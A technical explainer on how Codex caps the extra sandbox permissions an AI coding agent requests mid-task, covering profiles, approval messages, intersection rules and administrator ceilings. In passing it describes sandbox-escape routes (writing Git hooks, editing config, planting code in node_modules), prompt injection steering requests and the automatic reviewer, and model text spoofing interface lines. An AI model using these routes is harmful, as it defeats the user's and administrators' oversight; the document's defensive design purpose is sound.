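# Capping the permissions an AI model requests during a task

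## What the model can touch, and why it asks for more

A coding agent is a program that uses an AI model to do software work. It reads and edits files, runs commands and reports the result. Such agents often work on a developer's computer, where one bad command can delete files or send private data to a stranger. Vendors therefore limit the agent's commands to certain files and network destinations. Some also let the model request more access partway through a task, and a person or a program answers the request. Capping means that the answer can grant less than the model requested, but never more. OpenAI added requests of this kind to Codex, its open-source coding agent, in early 2026.

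### How an agent runs a command

The model produces only text. PurePC's *OpenAI ujawnia architekturę agenta Codex CLI* describes how that text leads to action. The agent program assembles a prompt from the user's message and other material and sends it to the model, which replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a terminal command. The program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends it back to the model, repeating this until the model stops requesting tools. Any limit on what the agent does to the machine must be enforced by this program, which OpenAI calls the harness, or by the operating system beneath it.

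*Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026) defines the terms for the exchange with the user. A turn begins when the user submits a message and ends when the agent finishes its work on that message, which may take many commands. A session, which OpenAI usually calls a thread, is the whole conversation. The client is the program in front of the user, such as a terminal, a desktop app or an editor. When the agent needs permission, Codex sends a message to the client and pauses the turn until the client replies. Some clients, such as JetBrains editors and Apple's Xcode, are outside integrations that OpenAI does not write.

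### The sandbox and the approval policy

Without a sandbox, an agent runs commands with all the permissions of the user who started it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which draws on the work of the company's AI red team, treats indirect prompt injection as the main danger. In this attack, someone plants instructions in a repository, a pull request or other text that the agent reads, and the model follows them. The most common defence is to have a person approve the agent's actions, but NVIDIA warns that people who do this repeatedly get used to approving without looking. InfoQ's *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents* (2026) reports that Codex users on Windows without a sandbox had to either approve nearly every action or give the agent full access.

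A sandbox spares the user most of these decisions, because commands that stay within its limits can run without a prompt. As OpenAI explains in its account of the Windows version, the operating system starts each command with reduced permissions, and every process the command starts has the same limits. If Codex runs a package manager, which then runs a script it has just downloaded, the script can reach no more than the package manager could.

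The sandbox settles what commands can reach. A separate setting, the approval policy, settles when the agent has to stop and ask. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a page of the Codex documentation, lists three common policies:

- `untrusted`: Codex asks before it runs any command outside a trusted set.
- `on-request`: Codex works inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it.
- `never`: Codex does not ask.

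The last of these, `never`, gives the agent full access only when the user also removes the sandbox. With a read-only sandbox, the agent can neither change a file nor ask to, which suits an automated check on a build server. Handing approvals to an automatic reviewer also leaves the sandbox unchanged, since the reviewer receives only the requests that would otherwise have gone to the user.

### What the default profile allows

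Codex describes the limits of the sandbox in a permission profile, a named list of file rules and network rules. Each file rule marks a path as `read`, `write` or `deny`, and a rule for a narrower path overrides a rule for a wider one. A profile can therefore allow writing across a whole project but deny access to the files that hold its passwords. A deny rule inside an otherwise allowed area is called a carve-out.

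OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three built-in profiles: `:read-only`, `:workspace` and `:danger-full-access`, which removes the restrictions. The nearest equivalent of `:workspace` in Codex's older settings is `workspace-write`. Codex recommends that mode, with on-request approvals, for any folder under version control. For other folders it recommends read-only, presumably because the user couldn't easily undo the agent's edits.

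In ordinary work, `:workspace` is the baseline set of permissions that the agent has before it asks for more. OpenAI's article *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the reasoning behind each part of it.

Commands can write in the workspace, which is the folder the agent is working in, and in the system's temporary folders, so Codex doesn't need permission for each edit. Inside the workspace, `.git` and `.codex` stay read-only because both hold files that take effect outside the sandbox. A Git hook, for example, is a script that Git runs automatically at moments such as a commit. An agent that could write one could get its own code to run later on the user's account, outside the sandbox. An agent that could edit `.codex/config.toml` could loosen its own limits for the next session. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also lists `.agents` as read-only, and the protection covers everything inside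 these directories. Because `git commit` writes to `.git`, the agent cannot commit its work under the baseline permissions.

**Reads.** Commands can read almost any file that the user can read. Compilers and build tools depend on libraries and settings all over the machine, so a profile that allowed reads only in the workspace would break many ordinary jobs. OpenAI acknowledges that a settings file containing an API key may therefore stay readable elsewhere on the disk. NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the workspace, but its mandatory controls cover only network access, writes outside the workspace and writes to configuration files. GitLab's sandbox for its Duo agents blocks the `~/.ssh` folder, where login keys are stored. Codex users who want stricter limits can write a profile that denies access to the whole disk except the system paths that common tools need.

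Commands have no network access by default, so a command that has read an API key cannot upload it directly. This default is much of the reason the broad read access is tolerable, and a reviewer should judge the two together. Anyone who gives a command open network access also lets it send out whatever it can read. The default also blocks legitimate downloads, including those of libraries the project depends on.

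An agent can still cause harm with all of this in force. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that plants malicious code in a project's installed copy of Prettier, a tool that formats source code. The copy sits in `node_modules`, inside the workspace, so the sandbox permits the change. Git often ignores that folder, so `git status` may not show the change. If the user's editor runs Prettier on every save, the next save runs the malicious code outside the sandbox.

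### An install that does not fit

Suppose a developer asks Codex to fix the date handling in a JavaScript project. The model reads the code, chooses a small library for the job and adds it to `package.json`, the file that lists the project's dependencies. These steps stay within the baseline, and the developer sees no prompt. Then the model requests `npm install`, which starts the package manager npm.

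To finish the install, npm has to download the library from a public registry, save a copy in a cache, and unpack it into `node_modules`. The cache is in the user's home folder (`~/.npm`), where other projects can reuse it. The sandbox permits the unpacking but blocks the download, because commands have no network access, and the write to the cache, because the cache is outside the workspace. The install fails, so the model cannot test its fix.

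Some systems avoid this by installing dependencies first. Codex cloud, which runs on OpenAI's servers, has a setup phase with network access. Before the agent starts work, OpenAI removes any stored secrets and, by default, turns off network access. GitLab lets a project run a setup script before the agent starts. Both arrangements suit dependencies known beforehand. Here the need arose in the middle of a turn, and there are three ways to handle it.

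**A wider profile from the start.** The developer could have begun the session with a profile such as this one:

```toml
default_permissions = "npm-work"

[permissions.npm-work]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.npm-work.filesystem]
"~/.npm" = "write"

[permissions.npm-work.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.npm-work.network.domains]
"registry.npmjs.org" = "allow"
```

This profile keeps the protections of `:workspace` and adds one folder and one internet host. The developer can think it through before the work starts, and Codex then has no reason to interrupt. This is probably the best answer for a daily need, and OpenAI itself advises users who want a broader boundary to change the defaults rather than rely on one-off exceptions. But the developer has to foresee the need, and the access lasts for the whole session and covers every command, including those unrelated to npm. Leaving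 a shared cache open is also risky because, as OpenAI points out, other tools may later execute files from shared directories outside the sandbox.

**Running the command outside the sandbox.** The model can instead ask to run `npm install` without a sandbox. This nearly always works, and nobody has to find out which permission was missing. According to ilsoftware.it's *GitHub Copilot aggiunge una sandbox locale*, Copilot can make a similar offer when its sandbox blocks an operation, and company administrators can forbid it.

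npm packages can include scripts that run during installation, so approving this one command may give strangers' code access to everything the user can reach. That code could read the keys, upload them and rewrite the Git hooks, even though npm needed only a network connection and access to a folder. Codex also lets users write rules that make commands with a given prefix always run outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI, such rules are often a better fit than broadly expanding access. That is reasonable for a command that does the same thing each time, but much less so for one that fetches new code.

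The last option is a specific request, which keeps the command in the sandbox and widens the sandbox by a stated amount. *Introduce Feature::RequestPermissions* (Hurd, 2026) added a first version to Codex in February, letting the model ask to run a command inside the sandbox with additional permissions, such as writing to one folder. In March, *Add request permissions tool* (Mousseau, 2026) added a separate tool that lets the model ask the client for more access during a turn.

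In the npm case, the request would have two items: network access and permission to write to `~/.npm`. If the developer agrees, `.git` and `.codex` stay read-only and the rest of the home folder stays closed to writes. The method depends on the model knowing what the command needs. If the model asks for too little, the install fails again and the developer gets a second prompt. Even this smaller set of permissions carries risk, because an install script with open network access and Codex's broad read access could find an API key and send it away. The network item therefore needs the closest review.

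### The capping rule

The developer can approve only part of a request. For instance, they might allow network access but refuse access to the cache, since npm can use a cache folder inside the workspace. Mousseau expects the client to return "an approved subset" of what the model requested, and the agent continues with that. The capping rule guarantees that the grant is a subset by including only the access that appears in both the request and the answer.

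The rule prevents a reply from granting more access than the model requested. Suppose the request names `~/.npm` and the reply allows writes to the entire home folder. This could happen because the client has a bug or fills in its replies from a stored list of permissions the user once granted. A reviewing program might also answer in broad terms, or a user who can edit the path might type the parent folder by mistake. In all these cases, a capped system grants only `~/.npm`.

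Applying the rule in the harness makes sense because one check there covers every client. Chen reports that developers have written Codex clients in Go, Python, TypeScript, Swift and Kotlin, and that some partners, such as Xcode, keep an old client while upgrading the version of Codex it uses. If the harness relied on each client to narrow its own replies, any client that failed to do so would leave the rule unenforced.

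A request that is too broad to begin with is not narrowed. If the model asks for write access to the whole home folder to install one library, and the developer says yes, the approval matches the request and the agent can write to the whole folder.

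## Writing the request and showing it to the user

Codex gives the model three ways to request more access during a turn, but only one lets the user grant part of the request.

### Three kinds of request

When the model runs a shell command, it can attach a setting that tells Codex how to treat that command. *Clarify sandbox permission override helper semantics* (Cunningham, 2026) defines three values for this setting. Under `use_default`, the command runs in the unchanged sandbox, and the model requests no extra permissions. Under `with_additional_permissions`, the command stays in the sandbox, and Codex adds the listed permissions for that command only. Under `require_escalated`, the model asks to run the command outside the sandbox.

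The model makes the remaining kind of request through a separate tool, `request_permissions`. It calls this tool on its own, usually before it runs the commands that need the access, and the grant also covers later commands.

| | `request_permissions` | `with_additional_permissions` | `require_escalated` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the request | A separate tool call | A setting on one command | A setting on one command |
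| Where commands run | Inside the sandbox | Inside the sandbox | Outside the sandbox |
| Extra access | The listed permissions | The listed permissions | Everything the user's account can reach |
| Commands that can use it | Later commands in the turn or session | That command | That command |
| Possible answers | Any part of the request | Accept or decline the whole | Accept or decline the whole |

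The capping rule applies to `request_permissions` because the reply is a list of permissions (last row), which Codex can compare with the request. When a command needs approval, the client can reply only with a single decision, such as `accept` or `decline`, so a user who wants to allow one folder out of two has to decline and hope that the model asks again for less.

The similar names have already caused confusion inside Codex. Cunningham found that a function called `requires_additional_permissions()` also returned true for `require_escalated`. A developer reading a check that used it could easily think a command would stay in the sandbox when it was about to leave. Cunningham added two functions with accurate names and a test of all three, but did not change the original function's behaviour because several existing checks relied on its broad meaning. Anyone who builds both kinds of request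 should keep them separate in the code and in the prompt, since the user takes a much larger risk when a command leaves the sandbox.

Running a command outside the sandbox is the oldest of the three options. Hurd added the first version of `with_additional_permissions` on 24 February 2026. A day later, Celia Chen's *migrate additional permissions to PermissionProfile* (2026) replaced its separate lists of readable and writable paths with a permission profile, so that requests had the same structure as the rest of the system. Mousseau added `request_permissions` on 8 March.

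In March 2026, OpenAI listed the tool among Codex's optional features as under development and off by default. *Codex CLI Feature Flags in v0.135* (2026) describes features at that stage as internal, with a warning for anyone who enables them. Its list of documented features at the end of May does not include the tool.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has since turned the tool on by default. OpenAI's *config sample* from September 2026 includes a `request_permissions` setting, but this only controls whether Codex passes the tool's requests to the user or denies them automatically. It does not make the tool available to the model. Running `codex features list` prints the stage and current state of each feature in an installed copy.

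A reviewer should also know that turning off the tool's requests leaves the command-level ones in place. A different setting, `sandbox_approval`, controls `with_additional_permissions`.

### The exchange between Codex and the client

Clients communicate with Codex through a component called the app-server. The messages use JSON-RPC, a standard format in which each request has an ID and the reply repeats it. Mousseau's change and OpenAI's guide to the component, *codex-app-server*, give the sequence:

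1. The model calls `request_permissions` with a list of permissions and a reason.
2. Codex records the call as pending, and the turn pauses.
3. The app-server sends the client a request named `item/permissions/requestApproval`.
4. The client shows it to the user and returns the permissions that the user allows.
5. Codex drops anything that the request did not contain and records what is left as the grant.
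6. The tool call resumes, and the model continues its work. Later commands in the same turn can use the grant without a new request.

The guide's example is a request to write to two directories. Without the IDs that tie it to a conversation and a turn, the message looks like this:

```json
{
  "method": "item/permissions/requestApproval",
  "id": 61,
  "params": {
    "permissions": {
      "fileSystem": { "write": ["/Users/me/project", "/Users/me/shared"] }
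    },
    "reason": "Select a workspace root",
    "cwd": "/Users/me/project"
  }
}
```

The `permissions` field contains the request itself, which can cover files, the network or both. The `reason` field holds an explanation for the user. The `cwd` field gives the current working directory, which Codex uses to resolve any relative paths in the request.

In the example, the user allows the first directory and leaves out the second:

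```json
{
  "id": 61,
  "result": {
    "permissions": {
      "fileSystem": { "write": ["/Users/me/project"] }
    },
    "scope": "session"
  }
}
```

The grant lasts into later turns if the `scope` field is set to `session`, and ends with the current turn if the field is omitted. The documented request has no `scope` field, so the model cannot formally ask for a longer grant, although it could argue for one in the reason it gives.

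After this answer, commands can write to `/Users/me/project` for the rest of the session, but the sandbox still blocks writes to `/Users/me/shared`. If the task needs the shared folder, the model has to find another way or make a second request. The example makes most sense for a session that began as read-only, because the project folder would already be writable under the `:workspace` profile.

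### What counts as a yes

Two rules in *codex-app-server* determine how Codex reads the answer. Any permission that the answer omits counts as denied, and Codex ignores any permission that was not in the request. For the two-directory request, they work out as follows:

| Client returns write access to | Codex grants write access to |
|---|---|
| `/Users/me/project` and `/Users/me/shared` | Both directories |
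| `/Users/me/project` | `/Users/me/project` |
| `/Users/me/project` and `/Users/me/photos` | `/Users/me/project` |
| `/Users/me/shared/icons` | `/Users/me/shared/icons` |
| No directory | No directory |

Because an omission counts as a refusal, most client mistakes deny access. If a client loses an item while copying the request into its answer, the model doesn't get that item. The same should happen if an old client doesn't recognise a type of permission OpenAI added after the client's release. But Codex cannot tell a deliberate refusal from a lost field, so the model may repeat a request that the user has already turned down.

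The rule on extra permissions protects `/Users/me/photos` in the table. But Codex drops the extra directory instead of treating the answer as an error, so a user who picked that directory in the client may believe the agent can now write there. Clients should therefore offer only choices within the request.

The protocol allows partial answers, but it can't make a client offer them. A client with two buttons, Allow and Deny, complies with both rules, but its users still have to accept or refuse the two directories together. A checkbox beside each item would fix this.

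### Showing the directory behind a relative path

A request can use `:cwd` for the working directory and `:project_roots` for the top folders of the project instead of spelling out every path. It can also contain relative patterns. For example, a rule that denies access to `**/*.env` covers every file below the starting folder whose name ends in `.env`. All of these are ambiguous unless the reader knows which folder they start from.

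In the tool's first weeks, clients did not receive that folder. A reviewer pointed out that Codex kept the working directory to interpret the answer but left it out of the message to the client. The comment was on pull request 18275, a proposed change to Codex's code titled *sandboxing: intersect permission profiles semantically* (bolinfest, 2026). When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's working directory can differ from the one the user sees in the conversation.

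Suppose a developer has a conversation open on `/Users/me/shop`, and Codex hands part of the job to a second agent that works in `/Users/me/infra`. The second agent requests write access to `:cwd`. The prompt appears in the shop conversation, so the developer takes `:cwd` to mean the shop folder and agrees. Codex then grants write access to the infra folder. The capping rule does not prevent this, because the `:cwd` in the answer matches the `:cwd` in the request.

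The comment proposed either including the working directory in the message or converting relative entries to full paths before sending them. bolinfest chose the first and merged the change on 21 April 2026. Codex now records the directory before it waits for the answer, so the grant applies to the directory the user reviewed even if the agent later works elsewhere. It also replaces `:cwd` with the full path before storing the grant for reuse.

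Each client must still convert the paths itself. If a client receives `cwd` but prints `:cwd` in the prompt, the user learns no more than before. Converting the paths on the server would have solved the problem for every client. Codex already does this for permissions attached to a single command. According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, any file paths in those requests are absolute when they reach the client.

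A new design should probably support both full paths and patterns. Full paths are easier to display correctly, but some entries can't be written as a fixed list of paths. For example, a command might create a new `.env` file after the user has answered, and the deny rule has to cover that file too. The prompt needs to show each pattern together with its starting folder.

### How much to request

A request for access to a directory covers everything beneath it. This is appropriate for `npm install`, because npm creates many cache files whose names nobody can list beforehand. But a command that writes to `~/reports/june.csv` needs access only to that file, and access to all of `~/reports` would let the agent overwrite earlier reports.

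A request that is too narrow leads to a second permission prompt, so the model should usually request access to the smallest folder dedicated to the tool it is using, such as `~/.npm` for npm.

A request can also contain exceptions. One comment on bolinfest's change discusses a request to write to the working directory except for a `secret` folder inside it. When the model excludes the sensitive part, the user doesn't have to spot it and remove it from the request. The overlap calculation then has to preserve the exception, which an early draft of the change failed to do.

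**Network.** Network access in these requests is a single on/off value, `network.enabled`. To download a library from `registry.npmjs.org`, the model has to request access to the whole network, and the user can't grant access to only that host. But a permission profile can name individual domains, as the npm profile in the previous section did.

Codex has another kind of prompt that does ask about a specific host. When Codex manages a command's network access, it can prompt the user as the command tries to connect. OpenAI specifies that this prompt contains the host and the protocol. If several commands are waiting for the same host, protocol and port, one prompt can cover them all, but a different port on the same host needs a separate prompt. The client can answer with a rule that allows the host from then on.

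For the npm install, the developer would see `registry.npmjs.org`, the address the command is trying to reach, whatever the model had written about the command's purpose. They could judge that address alone. But the prompt arrives while the command is already running, and a build that downloads from six hosts could interrupt the user six times.

A designer who is not tied to Codex's format should let the request list the hosts it needs, so that the user can review them together before anything runs. Network access can still do harm after this review. For example, the npm registry also accepts uploads, so that developers can publish packages, and a malicious script could use an attacker's account to publish whatever it had read.

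If a task needs both file and network access, the model should request them together, because a user who sees them in separate prompts may never consider what a command could do with both. This works well only if the client lets the user refuse individual permissions. Otherwise, the model can attach an unnecessary permission to one the task requires.

### The model's reason

The model writes the `reason` field. The user can't tell from the reason in OpenAI's example, "Select a workspace root", what the agent would do in the shared directory. "Copy the new icons to the shared folder, where the website build looks for them" would be more useful, because the user could compare it with the task and the path.

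The model's reason for a request can be clear but false. The model may have misunderstood what a command needs. It may also be following instructions that an attacker planted in the repository. An attacker who can get the model to request access to the home folder can also get it to write that the tests require that access, so the explanation will probably sound routine.

The permission isn't limited to the reason the model gives for it. If the user allows writes to `~/.npm` so that the model can cache a library, any later command in the turn can also write there, even one unrelated to npm. The user is therefore deciding whether all the remaining commands in the turn should have this access.

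The model's explanation is easier to check when the request is attached to one command, because the prompt normally includes the command and the user can compare the explanation with what is about to run. The documented `request_permissions` message contains no command, so the user depends more on the model's account. For a single command, `with_additional_permissions` gives the user more information and a grant that ends sooner, but in Codex only `request_permissions` lets them allow just part of the access.

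Codex already limits its reliance on the agent's explanations in automatic approval reviews. When a blocked command goes to the reviewer for another attempt, Codex provides the actual sandbox or network reason for the retry and does not replace it with the agent's own justification.

Client developers can do something similar for human users by building the prompt from the structured fields and putting the model's text below them. For the npm request, it might look like this:

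```text
Allow more access for the rest of this turn?

[ ] Write to /Users/me/.npm and everything inside it
[ ] Connect to any internet host

Working directory: /Users/me/shop
Explanation written by the model:
  npm install needs to download a date library and cache it.
```

The client writes the two access lines itself from `permissions`, so the model cannot soften them. The client should display the explanation as plain text and limit its length. Otherwise the model could add line breaks and a sentence such as "Codex has verified this request", and the user might mistake that sentence for part of the interface. Both boxes start empty, so the developer has to choose each item.

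## Deciding who may narrow a request and who may widen it

When each item in a permission prompt has its own checkbox, the answer can differ from the request. The system then needs a rule for combining the two, which determines whether the person answering can only remove items from the request or also add them.

### Four possible rules

In the npm example, the model requests write access to `~/.npm` and access to the network. The table shows what the agent gains if the developer allows only the folder, or if a faulty client returns write access to the whole home folder along with network access. The last row assumes the developer's company forbids network access.

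| Rule | The user allows only `~/.npm` | The client returns the home folder and the network |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse the whole request | The client can't send this answer | The client can't send this answer |
| Let the answer replace the request | `~/.npm` | Home folder and network |
| Keep only the intersection | `~/.npm` | `~/.npm` and network |
| Keep the intersection, within a ceiling | `~/.npm` | `~/.npm` |

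Approving or refusing the whole request is the easiest rule to build because it requires no overlap calculation. Codex uses it for permissions attached to a single command. The rule suits a command that would fail halfway with only part of its access, but a user who objects to one item may give in and accept everything.

If the user's answer replaces the request, the user has the most control. For example, if npm keeps its cache in `/data/npm` and the model requests a different directory, the developer could correct the path in the same prompt. The danger is that the answer becomes a general instruction to change the sandbox. Any client could send one, and the harness would have nothing to check it against.

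The harness takes the intersection of the request and the answer, so it grants only permissions that appear in both. A stricter version would refuse the whole answer if it included anything outside the request. That would expose a faulty client quickly, but a single extra permission would block a task the user had agreed to. It is probably better to remove the extra permissions and send the client a warning.

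### The cap as a formula

With a ceiling included, the agent's permissions after an answer are:

```text
effective = (baseline ∪ (request ∩ answer)) ∩ ceiling
```

The symbol ∩ means the items both sides share, and ∪ means all the items from either side. The system takes the permissions that appear in both the request and the answer, adds them to the baseline, and removes anything above the ceiling. If the ceiling permits both the folder and the network in the npm request, an answer that matches the request adds both to the agent's baseline. A wider answer adds nothing more, and an empty or unrelated answer leaves the agent with only its baseline.

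Codex may be stricter than the formula when the answer names a parent folder. bolinfest writes that Codex's intersection "rejects broader grants". If the request names `~/.npm` and the answer names the home folder, Codex probably drops that entry and grants no extra file access. This enforces the cap, but the install would fail even though the user meant to allow more than was requested.

The baseline sits outside the inner brackets, so a refusal does not remove access the agent already had. The code must still handle an empty answer correctly. *codex-core* (2026) describes a fix for requests that contained an explicitly empty list of readable paths. If the user granted nothing, Codex could keep that empty list and store the result as an active permission. Code that checked only whether a grant existed would then have wrongly concluded that the user had granted something.

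The ceiling comes last so that it also limits the baseline. If it applied only to the grant, a developer could avoid it by starting the session with a wider profile.

### Why the cap applies to the user

The harness limits what a user may approve because it receives the user's decision only as a message from the client. The limit applies even when the user owns the machine and could change the sandbox settings or run the command by hand.

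If the prompt shows `~/.npm` and the reply names the home folder, the harness can't determine whether the user chose the wider path or a faulty client added it. It can safely treat only what it sent to the client for approval as something the user may have agreed to, so approval of `~/.npm` doesn't extend to the home folder.

The claim of ownership is even weaker when a program answers the request. bolinfest applied the same intersection to decisions by Guardian, the automatic reviewer in Codex. If text planted in a repository misleads the reviewer into giving a broad answer, the grant still can't exceed the request. An attacker who also controls the request can get around this limit by asking for more.

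As a result, the model sets the maximum that anyone can grant in reply, which is awkward because the sandbox exists to restrain the model. The model can't gain access just by requesting more, since it gets only what the reply grants. But a user who knows the task better than the model can't widen a request that is too small.

### When the user wants to grant more

Suppose a developer keeps six services in separate folders under `~/work` and asks Codex to rename a field that all of them use. Codex requests write access to `~/work/api`, then `~/work/billing`, and so on. After the second prompt, the developer would happily allow all of `~/work` at once, but the cap prevents this. The extra prompts may lead the developer to read each one less carefully.

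For a single task, the simplest solution is to tell the model to request `~/work`. The developer sees one more prompt, showing the wider path, and the grant still ends with the turn unless they choose otherwise.

Users who regularly need wider access can change the settings. For work that spans several directories, OpenAI recommends writable roots, which are extra folders that commands can change without a prompt. OpenAI's (2026) account of how its own staff use Codex includes a configuration that makes `~/development` writable from the start. Users thus answer individual requests in the prompt and change the general boundary separately in the settings.

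Settings also have drawbacks. They last until someone removes them, so a folder opened for an afternoon's work may stay open for months. They are also easy to get wrong. According to OpenAI, permission profiles don't combine with the older sandbox settings, and if `sandbox_mode` appears in any loaded configuration file, Codex normally uses the older settings instead of the user's default profile. A developer could add `~/work` to a profile and find that nothing has changed. At worst, they might lose patience and choose `:danger-full-access`, which allows far more than the parent folder they wanted to open.

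I would not remove the cap to solve this, at least in a system with many clients from outside developers. An editable path would be easier to defend in a product where the same company writes both the harness and the only client.

The harness can also offer the wider grant without dropping the cap. When Codex asks for approval of a command, it can also propose a rule for similar commands, and the user can accept both together. A permission request could likewise include `~/work` as a separate, unticked item. The harness should determine that item, because a model that could add wider alternatives might do so every time.

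### How older systems combine permissions

OAuth 2.0 is a standard that lets an app use part of someone's account on another service, such as their calendar, without their password. The app requests scopes, which are named kinds of access, and an authorization server issues a token for them. The app, which OAuth calls the client, corresponds to the model here.

*OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) allows the server to "fully or partially ignore" the requested scope based on its own policy or the user's instructions. If the granted scope differs from the requested one, the server must tell the app what it granted. This rule covers any difference, not just a narrower scope, so this part of the standard does not forbid granting more. If the app leaves the scope out, the server must either apply a default or reject the request.

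This is closer to letting the answer replace the request than to capping it. It is less risky here than it would be in Codex because the authorization server decides the scope and issues the token itself, whereas Codex receives its answer from a separate program. The duty to report the result is worth copying, since a model that doesn't know which permissions it received will waste time on commands that can't work.

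OAuth is stricter when an app renews its access. The renewal request must not include any scope that the user did not originally grant, a rule Neil discusses in *Evaluation of Scope Management in Refresh Token Behavior*, an email to the OAuth working group.

AWS, Amazon's cloud service, has a closer equivalent of the ceiling. Its *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* describes a boundary as the maximum that a user's own policies can grant. The boundary grants no access by itself. In the documentation's example, Shirley's boundary covers three services, but her only policy allows her to create new users. She can't do anything in AWS because creating users is outside her boundary and she has no policy allowing her to use the three services.

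A program can also pass a session policy when it starts a temporary session. The session then has only the permissions that the account's policy, the session policy and the boundary all allow. This resembles the intersection in Codex, except that an AWS session starts from the account's permissions and removes some, while a Codex grant adds to a small baseline. Nobody answers a prompt during the AWS session either.

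A ceiling such as the AWS boundary may fail to block access that it doesn't explicitly deny. Some AWS policies are attached to a resource, such as a stored secret, instead of a user. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that, within one account, AWS combines these with the user's own policies by union, so permission from either is enough. In another AWS example, a user named Nikhil can read a secret because the secret's own policy allows it, although his boundary never mentions secrets. He can't open a storage bucket of logs, even if the bucket's policy allows it, because his boundary explicitly denies access to that bucket.

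The formula in ATH Protocol, a scheme for issuing access tokens to AI agents, is the nearest to the one above:

```text
effective = agent-approved ∩ user-consented ∩ requested
```

The operator of an online service decides in advance what each agent may do. The user then consents to some of those permissions, and the agent requests what it needs for the task. In the published example, the operator has approved an agent to read products, change a shopping cart and write orders. The user consents only to the products and the cart, so the agent's token doesn't include permission to write orders.

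ATH has no baseline permissions, so an agent gets an error and no token if its permission lists don't overlap, whereas a Codex agent can keep working in its original sandbox. ATH also returns the approved and consented lists with the token, which shows the agent whose decision removed a permission. That would help in Codex, where a model might reasonably ask the user again after a refusal but has no reason to ask again for something the administrator forbids.

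### Why a ceiling is a separate decision

A cap based on the request can't enforce a rule that the user can override by approving an exception. In the forum post *Clarifying the relationship between sandbox.json and required_permissions*, a user of Cursor, an AI code editor, describes setting a project's network policy to deny every destination. The agent could still specify `required_permissions: ["network"]` and get network access once the user approved. The user found no official way to turn these requests off and asked for a strict mode that would.

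Taking the intersection of the request and the answer would not have helped, because both included network access. The disagreement was over what "deny" meant in the settings file. Cursor treated it as part of the baseline, which an approved request can extend, while the user expected it to set a limit that approved requests could not exceed.

Both meanings are useful, so a design should give them separate settings. OpenAI's own network policy for Codex does this by sorting destinations into three groups. Commands can reach `*.openai.com` without a prompt because it is on the allowed list, which is part of the baseline. They can't reach `pastebin.com` because it is on the blocked list, which is part of the ceiling. Codex has to ask for access to any domain on neither list.

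If the user can edit the permission ceiling in the same window as the prompt, it protects against a hasty click but not a determined user. A company that wants to bind its staff has to put the ceiling where they can't change it.

### Whether Codex's administrator rules limit approved requests

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes a file called `requirements.toml`, in which administrators set rules that users can't override. Only some of these rules still apply after a user approves a request, and the documentation doesn't make clear which ones in every case.

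| Requirement | What it controls | Does it limit an approved request? |
|---|---|---|
| `deny_read` | Paths that commands can't read | Probably, inside the sandbox |
| `denied_domains` | Hosts that commands can't reach | Probably, inside the sandbox |
| `allowed_sandbox_modes` | Sandbox modes that users can select | Not documented |
| `allowed_permission_profiles` | Profiles that users can select | Not documented |
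| `allowed_approval_policies` | When Codex asks for approval | Yes, if `never` is the only policy allowed |

The evidence is strongest for denied reads. Codex used to describe its permissions to the model as a general sandbox mode, which could leave out individual denied paths. *Surface filesystem permission profiles in prompt context* (bolinfest, 2026) changed this in May. Codex now lists the denied paths, marks each one `escalatable="false"`, and tells the model that they are policy restrictions and not to request access to them. The automatic reviewer also receives the denied paths.

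These instructions to models, however, don't establish what happens if the model asks anyway and a person says yes. An administrator who depends on `deny_read` should test this by having the model request a harmless file that the rule blocks, then approving the request. They should also test a command approved to run outside the sandbox, because OpenAI says that approved escalations "use their own controls". On native Windows, the rule leaves a gap even without an approval, because it covers Codex's direct file tools but not reads by shell commands.

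Network rules that deny a domain override rules that allow it. A denied domain such as `pastebin.com` should therefore stay blocked even after a request for network access is approved, as long as the command stays in the sandbox and its traffic goes through the managed proxy. The administrator's list of allowed domains doesn't turn on network access by itself.

The rules on modes and profiles are easier to misread. With `allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only"]`, a user can't select a mode that allows writing, but OpenAI does not say that this also blocks an approved request to write to one folder. Until a test shows otherwise, an administrator should assume that the setting limits only the baseline permissions. Also restricting the approval policy to `never` would block such requests, along with every other mid-task request, including harmless ones.

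Administrators can also control who answers a request. Navigara's *viyatb-oai* (2026) records a change from August that lets them require automatic review for particular models. Codex then rejects attempts to switch to an incompatible setting while it is running.

All of this depends on Codex having the rules when it starts. Companies can distribute them from OpenAI's servers, but if the download fails and Codex has no valid saved copy, it runs without them. A company that needs a dependable limit should therefore also install the rules on each machine, for example in `/etc/codex/requirements.toml`. Codex uses this file for anything the downloaded rules leave unset. The company also has to prevent the people the file restricts from editing it, just as an AWS administrator has to deny users the right to edit their own permissions boundary.

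## Computing the overlap between the request and the answer

To apply the capping rule, the harness has to work out what access the request and the answer have in common. The first Codex requests had a simple format. In *fix*, an early change to that format, a request for file access is two lists of full paths, one for reading and one for writing. By April 2026 a request could also contain exceptions, patterns and entries such as `:cwd`. That month bolinfest added a function called `intersect_permission_profiles`, which compares the access that two sets of rules allow, however the rules are written.

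### Why comparing text fails

The harness has to compare paths one whole folder name at a time. Suppose the model requests write access to `/srv/data` and the user allows `/srv/data/out`. An exact comparison finds no match, although the user has allowed part of the request. Checking whether one path begins with the other finds this overlap, but it also wrongly matches `/srv/data` with `/srv/database`.

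A path can lead outside the folder it appears to be in. `/srv/data/../../etc` starts in `/srv/data` but resolves to `/etc`, and `/srv/data/out` could be a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to another place on the disk. The harness therefore has to resolve `..` and links before it compares paths. Codex's permission profiles reject `..` in nested paths altogether.

In Codex, `write` includes `read`, so a command with write access to a folder can read its files as well as create, rename and delete them. If the request contains `write /srv/data` and the answer contains `read /srv/data`, the overlap is read access to that folder. A program that looked only for identical entries would miss this overlap.

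A `deny` rule blocks both reading and writing. If a request covers `/srv/data` but denies `/srv/data/secrets`, then `/srv/data/secrets/key.pem` is outside the request even though it is inside `/srv/data`. Profiles can also allow access to part of a denied directory. OpenAI gives the example of a profile that denies `~/Documents` but allows writing in `~/Documents/codex`. The harness therefore has to check every rule that applies to a path to determine whether access is allowed.

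A pattern such as `**/*.env` also covers files that don't exist yet, so the harness can't expand it into a complete list of paths when the answer arrives.

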